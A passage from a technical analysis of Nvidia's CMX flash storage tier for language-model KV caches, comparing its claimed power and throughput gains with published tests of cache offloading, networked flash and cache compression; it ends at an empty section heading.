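Nvidia's explanation in January supports the narrow reading. The company attributes the gain to leaving out the data protection that general-purpose storage provides. Omitting that protection can't save more power than the storage system uses.

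Suppose storage draws 5% of the power in a 100-megawatt data centre. If all of that storage handles KV cache and becomes five times as efficient, it needs one megawatt instead of five, which saves 4% of the data centre's power. Nvidia describes this benefit on its CMX product page as freeing power for GPUs. If the operator uses the four megawatts for more GPUs and their storage, the data centre can produce about 4.2% more tokens.

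The saving is smaller if storage also holds other data. If only half of the storage power goes to KV cache, the operator saves two megawatts. The difference between the fourfold figure for STX and the fivefold one for CMX hardly matters at this scale, because a fourfold improvement would save 3.75 of the five megawatts and a fivefold improvement would save four.

A fair measurement would also have to include the power that the BlueField-4s use. NAND Research notes that this includes power for their CPU cores and memory as well as for the circuits that handle encryption and checksums. The firm adds that omitting data protection saves energy only if recomputing lost caches takes less energy than protecting them would have. This is probably true in normal operation, because flash enclosures rarely fail.

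CMX could save much more energy by keeping GPUs from recomputing old context, as Nvidia also argues, but this saving is the throughput claim in another form. If the same GPUs produce five times as many tokens with about the same power, each token takes about a fifth of the energy. Even if both fivefold claims held in full, tokens per watt in the data centre above would rise about 5.2-fold, not the 25-fold that multiplying them would suggest.

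### Why the AgentX figure does not isolate CMX

Nvidia has published much larger numbers for the Vera Rubin system as a whole. In August, Koparkar (2026) reported in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that the system achieved up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the preceding rack system, GB300 NVL72, on SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark. Nvidia ran the test with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and specifies in its technical post on the result that the figure applies at 160 tokens per second per user.

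AgentX is a suitable test for a system that stores context. It replays coding-agent sessions with tool calls, subagents and contexts of up to a million tokens, and more than 95% of the input is reusable (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). But it measures the whole serving system, not storage alone.

Moving caches to CPU memory and storage is one of many causes Koparkar lists for the improvement. The others include new GPUs with faster links between them, 4-bit model weights, separate GPUs for prefill and decode, routing that takes caches into account, and GPU programs that combine several steps into one. In the technical companion to Elmeleegy's November post, Nvidia credits the same 30-fold gain to all five of its memory techniques together and gives no separate figure for CMX.

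The choice of user speed can also produce a large ratio, even if storage contributes nothing. Suppose a GPU holds 50 GB of model weights and has to give every user 160 tokens per second. A Rubin GPU can read 120 GB in the time available for each token, which leaves 70 GB for users' caches after the weights are read. A GPU with half the bandwidth can read 60 GB, which leaves only 10 GB. The Rubin GPU can therefore serve seven times as many users with twice the bandwidth. The ratio would be even larger at speeds closer to the older system's limit.

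A later Nvidia result shows this effect with full details. In November, Nvidia (2026) published results from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark, for the model Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The configurations were as follows:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests served at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
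| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |

The Rubin system produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt. Per GPU, the ratio is 28, because the power figure for each Rubin GPU is about two and a half times as high. The GB300 system could meet the speed requirement only when each GPU handled a single request, while the Rubin system could meet it with 32 per GPU. Nvidia discloses enough to show where the ratio comes from and that users of the Rubin system waited longer for the first token. It has published no comparable details for the fivefold CMX claim.

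Other tests of Rubin give different ratios. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200, an earlier Blackwell system, when running the model DeepSeek R1. With the same model, the cloud provider CoreWeave measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Rubin as on Blackwell. The whole-system ratios, which range from 5 to 30, therefore depend on the model, the required speed and the state of the software, and an operator can't tell from any of them how much CMX contributes.

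Measurements from inside AgentX servers suggest the share could be very small in some configurations. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test on B300 GPUs with 384 concurrent sessions. GPU memory could hold about 43 million tokens of cache and supplied 91% of the input. Another three terabytes of CPU memory added only 1.36 percentage points, because the sessions barely outgrew the GPU memory.

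On B200 GPUs, which had room for about 22 million tokens, GPU memory supplied 73% of the input for 196 sessions, and CPU memory supplied nearly 20%. Without the CPU memory, the server would have had to process almost four times as much text. The extra tier was therefore very useful on this system, although it was nearly useless on the other one with the same benchmark and model. On both systems, GPU and CPU memory together supplied more than 92% of the input. A flash tier could have supplied only part of the rest, because some of it was new text that no cache could have held.

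## What have tests of similar systems measured?

There appears to be no published measurement of CMX itself. The 30-fold gain that Nvidia reports is for a whole Rubin system, and Nvidia's storage benchmarks tested only the Vera CPU, with no language model running.

Other groups have tested systems that resemble CMX in some respects. Their results range from almost six times the throughput to no benefit. Most of the tests used Hopper GPUs such as the H100, two generations older than Rubin, and kept the cache in the same server as the GPU. The results therefore can't be used to estimate CMX's performance, but they show fairly clearly when a flash tier is worth having.

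### When faster memory is full

A flash tier adds little until the memory above it has filled up. Ozeri and colleagues measured this in September 2026 on two H100s with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Each simulated conversation began with a 12,000-token prompt and grew by 4,000 tokens a round for eight rounds, so about 81% of the input was text the model had already processed. The server worked on at most 64 requests at a time and could keep caches in GPU memory, in CPU memory and on its own flash drives.

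The results depended on the number of conversations in the pool:

- Up to about 64 conversations, GPU memory held everything, and offloading made little difference.
- Between 64 and 128, throughput fell sharply without offloading, but CPU memory was enough to prevent the drop.
- Beyond 128, CPU memory was full as well, and adding flash more than doubled throughput compared with the alternatives.

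Even then, flash did not restore the peak throughput that the server reached when everything fitted in faster memory.

Ozeri and colleagues measured only the GPUs that do prefill, so a whole service would gain less. If half of a service's GPUs do prefill and flash doubles their throughput, the service could handle the same load with half as many prefill GPUs. It would then need three quarters as many GPUs overall, so output per GPU would rise by a third.

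Red Hat's test on H100s produced a much larger gain. Singh reports 5.8 times the throughput, along with the cut in time to first token from 60 seconds to 10. The two improvements are almost the same size, which suggests that the server was overloaded. For any system in a steady state,

requests in progress = requests finished per second × time each request takes

If a test keeps the number of requests in progress constant, finishing 5.8 times as many per second means that each takes about a sixth as long. Requests therefore probably spent much of the original 60 seconds queued behind prefill for other requests. A 5.8-fold gain also means that avoidable work had taken up 83% of the server's time, by the formula for wasted GPU time in the previous section.

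Red Hat's result makes a fivefold gain believable for a badly overloaded server. It is weaker evidence for flash specifically, because tiered offloading also uses CPU memory, and CPU memory alone was enough for up to 128 conversations in the vLLM test.

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tutti*, separate the tiers more clearly. They sent questions about long documents to Llama 3 8B on an H100, using two public collections. Inputs in LEval range from 3,000 to 200,000 tokens, and many in LooGLE exceed 100,000. The cache hit rate depended heavily on where the server could keep its caches:

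| Largest tier available | LEval | LooGLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 8% | 4% |
| CPU memory, 256 GB | 53% | 24% |
| Flash, 14 TB | 84% | 86% |

On the LooGLE benchmark, replacing CPU memory with flash cut the share of input the model had to process from 76% to 14%. Flash was also cheaper at the cloud prices Qiu and colleagues assume, with 14 TB costing $1.15 an hour, compared with $2.25 for 256 GB of CPU memory.

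These conditions favour a large tier because the documents are long and the server receives them repeatedly. A higher hit rate lets the server avoid more computation, but it still has to load the matching caches, and in several tests this took most of the time.

### When the GPU waits for its cache

*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading*, from January 2026, calculates an extreme example from hardware specifications. A user asks Llama 3.1 405B a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document whose 33 GB cache is in CPU memory. Copying the cache to an H100 over PCIe takes about 500 milliseconds at the peak speed of 64 GB/s. Computing the new tokens takes 12.8 milliseconds at the GPU's peak speed, so the GPU is idle about 97% of the time.

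Without the stored cache, the GPU would have to process the whole document again. At the same peak speed, 65,000 tokens would take about 26 seconds, even leaving out most of the attention work. Loading the cache is more than 50 times as fast. In this example, the link has become the bottleneck for loading, so a faster GPU would barely shorten the wait.

On a server with eight H100s running vLLM and LMCache, the paper measured a sustained PCIe speed of 15 GB/s, 23% of the specified peak. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, a request with 65,000 cached tokens and 64 new ones spent 99% of its time on transfers, and a request with 8,000 cached tokens and 128 new ones spent 88%. Average GPU power was 28% of the maximum on chat conversations and 22% on questions about long documents.

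The test allowed only one output token per request to imitate a prefill-only server, so the server had little else to do during this idle time. A server that also runs decode could use some of that time to generate other users' answers.

GPU idle time was a bigger problem when the cache was stored on flash. Qiu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 64,000-token prompts, with three quarters of each prompt already cached. When LMCache loaded the cached part from two SSDs in the server, the H100 was idle for more than 70% of the total latency. When LMCache loaded the cache one layer at a time so that computation could begin sooner, the idle share rose to around 80%.

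The drives were fast enough, but LMCache's software could not use most of their speed. Together the drives could read 29 GB/s, slightly more than CMX can provide to one GPU. At that speed, the cached part of each prompt, about 6.4 GB, would have taken 0.22 seconds to read.

Qiu and colleagues also tested two versions of vLLM, each with the same version of LMCache. Restoring the cache from flash could be worthwhile with the December 2025 version, but recomputing it was faster with the March 2026 version, because three months of work on vLLM had sped up prefill. A storage product tested with old inference software can therefore look better than it would in current use.

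### Networked flash at DeepSeek

In February 2026, Wu and colleagues tested the system whose layout is most like CMX's. Its flash was in separate machines running DeepSeek's 3FS file system, and GPU servers reached it over a network. Each GPU server had eight Hopper GPUs and one 400 Gb/s storage link, or 6.25 GB/s per GPU. The workload was the DeepSeek agent runs described earlier.

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate servers. In the original system, only the prefill servers read old caches from storage, so their storage links were saturated while the decode servers' links were mostly idle. DualPath, by Wu and colleagues, reads through both sets of links. When the prefill side has the longer queue, a decode server fetches the cache and passes it to the prefill GPU over the much faster network that connects GPUs.

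For batches of agent runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, a 660-billion-parameter model, DualPath was up to 1.87 times as fast as the original system. That was close to the speed of an idealised version in which loading takes no time. With a 27-billion-parameter model, DualPath was up to 1.78 times as fast as the original system, but still 1.09 to 1.85 times slower than the idealised version.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a live service in which new agents arrived at random. They required the first token to arrive within four seconds and later tokens to take no more than 50 milliseconds each on average. Within these limits, DualPath could accept 2.25 times as many new agents per second with the large model and 1.67 times as many with the small one, for an average of 1.96 times.

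The original system already kept its caches on flash, so these figures measure the gain from extra bandwidth, not from adding a flash tier. The large model ran on two prefill servers and four decode servers, so DualPath let it read over six storage links instead of two. Throughput in the batch tests less than doubled because the GPUs became the bottleneck. The small model ran on one server of each kind, so DualPath doubled its links, and the gain was close to twofold because loading was still the bottleneck.

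Another comparison with the small model supports the same conclusion. The original system with two prefill servers and one decode server performed about as well as DualPath with one of each. Both could read through two storage links, despite the original system's extra server.

The largest test is encouraging for CMX. Wu and colleagues ran 48,000 agents on 1,152 GPUs, the number in Nvidia's Rubin pod, in 3,201 seconds. A system with 48 GPUs took 3,167 seconds to run 2,000 agents. Networked flash therefore served 24 times as many GPUs with almost no loss of speed per GPU.

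However, the test left out the pauses that are the main reason to have such a tier. Each agent sent its next request as soon as the last one finished, with no time for tools or people. Wu and colleagues estimate the amount of cache in use as follows:

working set ≈ new agents per second × average session time × half the final cache size

The calculation includes a factor of one half because a cache grows from almost nothing to its full size over a session. For the large model, the result was at most 681 GB across six servers, or about 114 GB each. CPU memory could have held that much if the operator had not needed it for anything else. The test is therefore stronger evidence that networked flash can be fast than that a service needs it.

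Pauses would increase the working set by making sessions longer. If sessions took ten times as long, 681 GB would become 6.8 TB. Wu and colleagues expect a hundredfold increase because they assume the system could also accept ten times as many new agents per second. A tenfold increase seems more accurate, because pauses don't reduce the computation each agent needs, so the GPUs could not handle many more new agents per second.

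### Small reads and late starts

Qiu and colleagues attribute much of LMCache's trouble with flash to the way inference engines arrange the cache. An engine divides it into small blocks scattered over GPU memory, with separate keys and values for every layer. For Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, a cache of 131,072 tokens in 64-token blocks consists of

2 × 64 × (131,072 ÷ 64) = 262,144 pieces

of roughly a tenth of a megabyte each. Software can group the pieces into larger chunks, but a chunk is reusable only if all its tokens match, so large chunks match fewer requests.

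LMCache can use GPUDirect Storage, Nvidia's technology for moving data from a drive to GPU memory without copying it through CPU memory. Even with it, the GPU was idle more than 70% of the time, because the CPU had to start each transfer. Other systems promoted mainly for their direct route to the GPU could have the same problem.

In Tutti, Qiu and colleagues' own system, the GPU requests the data itself. The CPU prepares a batch of transfers once per layer, and a reserved part of the GPU sends the commands to the drives. Tutti also schedules reads and writes separately, because doing both at once cut the drives' combined bandwidth by 60%.

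Tutti read up to 25.9 GB/s from the two drives, compared with 11.9 GB/s for LMCache with GPUDirect Storage. On LEval at the highest load, with the newer vLLM, Tutti's time to first token was 78.3% lower than with LMCache using GPUDirect Storage and 69.1% lower than with LMCache in CPU memory. When the time to first token was limited to one second, the server could handle twice as many requests with Tutti as with LMCache on flash, and 1.5 times as many as with LMCache in CPU memory. On LooGLE, Tutti's cost per token was about 27% lower than with LMCache using GPUDirect Storage.

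Flash outperformed CPU memory here because it could hold more caches, although each took longer to read. When Qiu and colleagues gave both tiers the same cached text, CPU memory was up to about 20% faster than Tutti at very high hit rates and about as fast at lower ones.

Tutti can hide most of the loading time by fetching the cache for one layer while the GPU computes another. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the GPU spent more time waiting than computing only when the hit rate exceeded 98.3%. Agents have hit rates close to that level, with 95.7% in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions and up to 98.7% in DeepSeek's longest agent runs. At such rates, the GPU has hardly any computation to do while the cache loads.

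Starting the transfer earlier also helps. *Building py-kvcache* (Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi, 2026) describes a cache for vLLM that begins reading from disk while a request is still waiting in the server's queue. In tests with small models, it loaded a cache of about 80,000 tokens from disk twice as fast as LMCache. The early start alone gave a 1.34-fold improvement at that length and a 1.66-fold improvement at about 40,000 tokens.

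This is the closest available measurement of prestaging, which Nvidia's claims for CMX rely on heavily. However, py-kvcache doesn't predict requests, and its early start helps only when a request has to queue, so it would do little for an agent that resumes on a lightly loaded server.

Kanichai and colleagues also found that larger transfers stop helping beyond a certain size. For a prompt of about 40,000 tokens, vLLM's own offloading software moved the cache between GPU and CPU memory in 21 transfers and LMCache used 640, but both reached 24 to 26 GB/s. The model, Llama 3.2 3B, needs 4.7 GB of cache at that length, so LMCache's transfers were about 7 MB each. Transfers of that size seem large enough to get the full benefit, at least between GPU and CPU memory. The scattered pieces in Qiu and colleagues' example are more than 50 times smaller.

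Copying one batch of data while the GPU computed the next helped vLLM's software more. With GPU memory, CPU memory and disk all in use, py-kvcache was 1.23 times as fast as LMCache but only came within about 4% of the speed of vLLM's built-in version. An operator can therefore get most of these improvements from standard software, and a test that compares a new storage product only with LMCache may overstate what the product adds.

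### When recomputing is faster

Reloading a cache can be far faster than recomputing it when documents are long. Kanichai and colleagues found that, on an RTX 4000 Ada workstation GPU, caches in CPU memory cut the time to first token by a factor of 2.2 for prompts of about 1,000 tokens and 32.8 for prompts of about 80,000.

The results were less impressive with recorded traffic from Alibaba's model service. Caching outside GPU memory shortened the time to first token on the workstation GPU but not on an H100, which could recompute a request of average length faster than the server could load its cache. The H100's own memory could also hold the cache for most of the text that came up again. It had 94 GB, and the models had only three or four billion parameters, which left room for more than half a million tokens of cache.

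Kanichai and colleagues conclude that a server should decide whether to use an external cache by measuring its own hardware, model and requests. Loading is worthwhile only if

time to load the cached part + time to compute the rest < time to compute everything

The server would skip the cache for any request too short to meet this condition. The paper's version of the test times "the rest" as if it were a separate prompt. This leaves out the time the new tokens take to attend to the cached ones, so the rule slightly favours loading.

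Storing caches can also slow responses when little text is repeated. Kanichai and colleagues replayed more than 10,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, at 32 requests a second. The prompts had little text in common, and the average time to first token was 206 milliseconds with LMCache and 128 with vLLM's own software. The difference came mainly from how the two programs write new caches, since there was little to read. A tier that stores every finished block, as Dynamo can, needs to keep those writes from delaying users who gain nothing from them.

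These negative results provide little direct evidence about agents, because agents typically send far longer inputs than those in the Alibaba traces. An operator that serves both short and long contexts could reasonably send only the long ones to flash.

### Fetching through a BlueField

*ShadowServe* (2025) is the nearest published test of using a DPU to deliver KV cache. It describes a system in which a BlueField-3 fetches compressed caches over the network, decompresses them and passes them to the GPU. Compression reduces the amount of data to send, but decompressing on the GPU leaves it less capacity for running the model, so ShadowServe uses the BlueField instead.

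ShadowServe reduced the time per output token under load by a factor of up to 2.2 compared with earlier systems. On network links of 20 Gb/s or less, it also reduced the time to first token by a factor of up to 1.38 and increased throughput by up to 35%.

This supports the general idea behind CMX, since it shows that a DPU can handle cached context without slowing the GPU. But the largest gain came from moving decompression off the GPU. In Nvidia's design, the BlueFields mostly take over work from the server's CPU, which may speed up the model much less.

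The network speeds are also very different. A 20 Gb/s link carries 2.5 GB/s, while CMX can give each GPU 12.5 to 25 GB/s. Compression saves less time on a faster link, and the DPU has to process data more quickly to keep up. BlueField-4 has much more computing power than BlueField-3, so it might keep up, but ShadowServe's results don't show whether it can. ShadowServe also didn't test the other half of Nvidia's design, in which BlueFields run the flash enclosures.

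### What carries over to Rubin

CMX would deliver caches to each GPU about as fast as the storage in these tests did, but the GPU would be much faster. The figures in the table are hardware maximums, except those marked as measured.

| Test | GPU | Where the cache was | Read speed for one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Hopper | networked flash | 6.25 GB/s if all servers read |
| Kanichai and colleagues | H100 and RTX 4000 Ada | one local SSD | 13.5 GB/s, measured |
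| *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading* | H100 | CPU memory | 15 GB/s, measured |
| Qiu and colleagues | H100 | two local SSDs | 29 GB/s |
| CMX, calculated from Nvidia's figures | Rubin | networked flash | 12.5 to 25 GB/s |

The January paper lists the H100's peak as about 2 petaflops, and Nvidia lists Rubin's as 50. Part of that 25-fold difference comes from Rubin's 4-bit number format, so the gap in practice is probably smaller. Rubin can still recompute text much faster than an H100, and each second it spends waiting wastes much more computing power. The finding that faster prefill can make flash pointless is therefore more relevant to Rubin than to the hardware Qiu and colleagues used.

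Model size has the opposite effect. Most of the unfavourable results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which need little computation but have fairly large caches. Excluding attention, prefill takes about 0.06 billion operations per kilobyte of cache for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.43 billion for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.06 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Each stored kilobyte therefore saves nearly 20 times as much computation with DeepSeek-V3 as with Llama 3.2 3B.

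That is close to the difference in peak speed between the two GPUs. Very roughly, a large model on Rubin should behave like a small one on an H100, and reloading should be worthwhile only for long contexts. This agrees with the break-even lengths in the previous section.

The storage bottleneck that Wu and colleagues found would probably be worse on Rubin. In their agent runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to load about 22 GB of cache for every petaflop of computation (10^15 operations). A Rubin GPU doing prefill at an effective 5 petaflops per second would need

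22 GB × 5 per second = 110 GB/s

to stay busy. CMX can supply 25 GB/s at most, so if every cache came from CMX, the GPU would be busy less than a quarter of the time. It could stay fully busy only if CMX supplied no more than about 23% of the cached data and nearer memory supplied the rest.

That division of work is plausible, because most reuse in Alibaba's coding clusters came soon enough for GPU or CPU memory to still hold the cache. CMX would hold the caches of agents that had paused for longer. But a service that relied on CMX for every turn, as DeepSeek did with 3FS, could hit the same bottleneck.

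The uneven use of storage links could also recur in a Rubin pod. Suppose a third of the pod's GPUs do prefill, as in DeepSeek's largest test. The BlueFields in their servers could receive 9.6 TB/s in total, while 31 to 36 flash enclosures could send 12.4 to 14.4 TB/s. The prefill servers' links would limit the total read rate, while the decode servers' links would have spare capacity. Reading through both sets of links, as DualPath does, could raise the total by 29% to 50%. DualPath was designed for a different network, but the idea does not depend on Hopper GPUs.

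Rubin servers should largely remove one bottleneck in these tests, the link that carries caches between CPU memory and the GPUs. On the H100 servers, this was a PCIe link with a peak speed of 64 GB/s. Nvidia lists the link between the Vera CPU and Rubin GPUs at 1.8 TB/s, and the CPU's memory can supply up to 1.2 TB/s. CPU memory will therefore be a much better place for paused caches on Rubin than it was on an H100, and with up to 1.5 TB for every two GPUs, it will take longer to fill. Flash began to help at around 128 conversations in the vLLM test, but that threshold would be much higher on a Rubin server with the same model.

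Tutti's solution to the problem of small reads doesn't transfer directly to CMX. Tutti's GPUs send commands to drives in their own server, whereas in CMX a BlueField in another machine controls the drives. Tutti's prototype fetches data from other servers through CPU memory, a route that Qiu and colleagues have not yet optimised. Small pieces can slow a networked tier too, because they come from the way engines arrange GPU memory. vLLM avoids many of them by combining pieces in CPU memory before it writes to storage. CMX would need to do something similar, or handle very large numbers of small transfers efficiently, to come close to the 25 GB/s that its network allows.

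## Could smaller caches or other kinds of memory replace the tier?

KV caches are shrinking fast. A million tokens of context takes 328 GB in the 80-layer model, but less than 1 GB in a model that DeepSeek described in September 2026. If other models' caches became that small, an operator could keep the caches of far more paused agents in memory it already owns. It can also store caches elsewhere, including in CPU memory, ordinary shared storage and a new kind of flash that sits beside the GPU.

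### Fewer bytes per token

The simplest way to shrink a cache is to store each number in fewer bits. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, adds one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average instead of 16. This would cut the 80-layer model's million-token cache to 92 GB. Nvidia's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes* reports an accuracy loss of less than 1% on coding, knowledge and long-context tests. The time to first token fell by a factor of up to three compared with an 8-bit cache, because the server evicted less data. That advantage narrows when the server has enough memory for either format.

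DeepSeek-R1 uses multi-head latent attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one compressed list of 576 numbers per token. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes

576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

or 70 GB for a million tokens. That is less than a quarter of the 80-layer model's cache, although DeepSeek-R1 has more than nine times as many parameters.

Ni, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) combined the two methods in *NVFP4-MLA*. Simply converting the compressed cache to 4 bits lowered DeepSeek-R1's average over nine benchmarks from 59.8 to 54.1 and Kimi-K3's from 80.3 to 63.8. On one scientific coding test, Kimi-K3 fell from 58% to 2%. The errors were largest in 64 of the 576 numbers, so the researchers also stored a 4-bit correction for those. This restored both averages to their original level, and DeepSeek-R1's cache still shrank to 22 GB per million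 tokens.

Other designs limit how many layers cache the whole text. A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, so its cache stops growing. Linear-attention and state-space layers condense the text into a state of fixed size. Hybrid models combine many of these layers with a few full-attention layers. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, the hybrid model Ring-2.5-1T needs about 36 times less cache memory than a conventional design. Latent attention reduces the cache by a factor of about 4.5, and using seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer reduces it by a factor of about 8.

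A fixed-size state is harder to reuse because it describes the text up to one point. A server can resume only from points where it saved a copy of the state, whereas an ordinary cache lets it resume after any complete block.

DeepSeek has gone furthest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts that model family's cache at about 2% of a common design with 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, the same as in the 80-layer model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor whose cache for the full context is a quarter the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. (The "Flash" in these names has nothing to do with flash memory.)

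Only four of its 40 layers create entries for the whole context, and most of the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens. From the published dimensions, an entry takes 288 bytes for the shared key and value and 68 bytes for an index that the model uses to find relevant text:

(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

The table compares these designs at a million tokens, whether or not each model accepts that many. Reload times assume 12.5 GB/s, a GPU's share of a busy CMX tier. The last column assumes each Rubin GPU gets 750 GB of CPU memory, half the maximum.

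| Model and format | Cache for a million tokens | Time to reload it | Contexts of 131,072 tokens in CPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-layer model, 16-bit | 328 GB | 26 seconds | 17 |
| 80-layer model, NVFP4 | 92 GB | 7.4 seconds | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 16-bit | 70 GB | 5.6 seconds | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit with correction | 22 GB | 1.8 seconds | 260 |
| Kimi-K3, mostly 4-bit, without its fixed-size states | 9 GB | 0.7 seconds | 630 |
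| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 GB | 0.07 seconds | 6,400 |

### Do smaller caches remove the need?

Shrinking each session's cache lets a server hold more sessions, but the server can still run out of memory. Ni and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions from AgentX on DeepSeek-R1, with 43 GiB for caches on each prefill GPU. Their 4-bit format fitted 60% more tokens into that space than an 8-bit one. The highest possible cache hit rate on these sessions was about 94–96%.

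| Sessions open at once | Hit rate, 8-bit | Hit rate, 4-bit | Time to first token, 8-bit (90th percentile) | Time to first token, 4-bit (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 2.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 32 | 87.6% | 92.4% | 11.9 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| 48 | 77.0% | 87.1% | 108 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 64 | 54.1% | 79.6% | 178 seconds | 80 seconds |

With 48 sessions, the 4-bit server reused about as much text as the 8-bit server did with 32, so 60% more room supported about 50% more sessions at the same hit rate. With 64 sessions, the 4-bit server was badly overloaded too.

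An operator that saves memory has a good reason to use it for more sessions, since each GPU can then serve more customers. Zhu and colleagues calculated that keeping paused caches for an hour took about five times the space of the active ones. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of bytes per token, so if the operator refills its HBM with active sessions, it needs as many terabytes for paused ones as before.

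Longer contexts also offset the savings from smaller caches. A million-token context needs 7.6 times as much cache as one of 131,072 tokens, which more than cancels the 4.7-fold saving of DeepSeek-R1's latent attention over the 80-layer model. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache by a factor of 368. Even with million-token contexts, an operator would need 48 times as many sessions to fill the same space. Its GPUs would have to do the computation for all of them, so the operator may well run out of computing power before memory.

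DeepSeek nevertheless keeps this model's cache on flash for at least 72 hours. It no longer stores the sliding-window part on flash, where that part took up nearly half the space in its DeepSeek-V4 service. Servers reuse that part only within minutes, so DeepSeek keeps it in a pool made from 10% of each machine's CPU memory. If it has expired when a user returns, the server reprocesses the last 128 tokens of the cached text to approximate it. DeepSeek reports that this barely affects answer quality.

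A rough calculation shows why flash is still useful here. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, or about 16 billion operations without attention. A GPU that did nothing but prefill, at an effective 5 petaflops, could process 312,500 new tokens a second and would produce

312,500 × 890 bytes = 278 MB of cache per second

That is 1 TB an hour, which would fill 750 GB of CPU memory in 45 minutes. Keeping everything for 72 hours would take 72 TB. A GPU that also runs decode would produce less, so CPU memory could plausibly hold an hour's worth of caches. Flash would then serve users who return after hours or days. For a model with such small caches, the flash wouldn't need to be especially fast.

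### Smaller caches also make flash more useful

Compression helps both CMX and its rivals, because a smaller cache takes less time to reload. Wu and colleagues calculated how much cache an agent's calls load per petaflop of computation, with contexts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. They found 117–267 GB for Qwen2.5-32B, which stores ordinary 16-bit keys and values, and only 4.8–5.8 GB for DeepSeek-V3. At an effective 5 petaflops per second, a GPU running DeepSeek-V3 would need to load 24 to 29 GB/s to stay busy, close to the 25 GB/s CMX can supply it. With Qwen2.5-32B, it would need at least 585 GB/s.

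Model designers are also reducing computation, which instead raises the amount of cache that must be loaded per petaflop. DeepSeek-V3.2 attends to only part of its context and has to load 13–36 GB per petaflop. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a call with 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones would load only 106 MB, but it needs so little computation that the ratio is still roughly 7 GB per petaflop. Loading the cache from flash on every call could keep the GPU waiting, even though each transfer takes milliseconds.

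### CPU memory and local drives

CPU memory is the strongest alternative to CMX for short pauses, and Nvidia recommends it for caches that sit idle during tool calls. The 80-layer model's 43 GB cache would take 0.04 seconds to return at the Vera CPU's peak memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s, compared with 1.7 seconds from a lightly loaded CMX tier. But CMX would have 21 times as much capacity per GPU.

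A test by the storage company NetApp shows that capacity can outweigh speed. It served Qwen3-8B to 15 simultaneous users on one GPU, with the cache either in 100 GB of CPU memory or on a 10 TB network volume. CPU memory was better when conversations began with 6,000 to 21,000 tokens of history, and the network volume was better from 26,000 tokens. At that length, 100 GB holds about 26 conversations. New users joined about every 19 seconds, so finished conversations took up space alongside those of the 15 current users.

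NetApp notes that more CPU memory would move the crossover to longer prompts. A Rubin GPU's share of CPU memory is up to 7.5 times as large as the memory in this test, so with the same model and number of users, the network volume's advantage would begin at much longer prompts.

CPU memory isn't always available for caches, though. Wu and colleagues point out that during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's servers use it for training data moved off the GPUs. They also consider CPU memory too expensive for services with very large numbers of open sessions.

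Local drives provide terabytes of storage without network traffic, which suits a service that runs on one server or can send each agent back to the same one. An option in vLLM also lets one server fetch cached text from another's CPU memory (Ozeri et al.). An operator could use it to move an agent off a busy server without buying separate storage, if the first server still has the cache.

### Ordinary shared storage

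Open software already does much of what CMX's software does. vLLM can write its cache to a network file system or an object store, and servers on the same file system share cached text automatically. Ozeri and colleagues note that object storage is typically cheaper per gigabyte than fast file storage. vLLM also handles hybrid models, and for a sliding-window layer it reloads only the tokens inside the window.

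As caches shrink, the distance between storage and GPU matters less. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how quickly a server with eight H200 GPUs produces cache while processing 32,000-token prompts. The rate was 60 Gb/s with MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention throughout, and 4.7 Gb/s with the hybrid MiMo-V2-Flash. Moonshot's researchers argue that at the lower rate, prefill and decode can run in separate data centres connected by ordinary Ethernet.

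In a case study with an internal trillion-parameter hybrid model, such a system had 54% higher throughput than one built from identical GPUs in a single cluster, or about 15% higher at equal cost. A cache that can be sent between data centres can also be sent to a storage system elsewhere in the same building, which weakens the case for placing special enclosures close to the GPUs.

However, according to the same paper, smaller caches are not sufficient, because requests arrive in bursts and vary widely in length, and network speed fluctuates. The system therefore sends only long prompts with little cached text to the remote GPUs, and each cluster keeps its own store of reusable caches.

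### High-bandwidth flash

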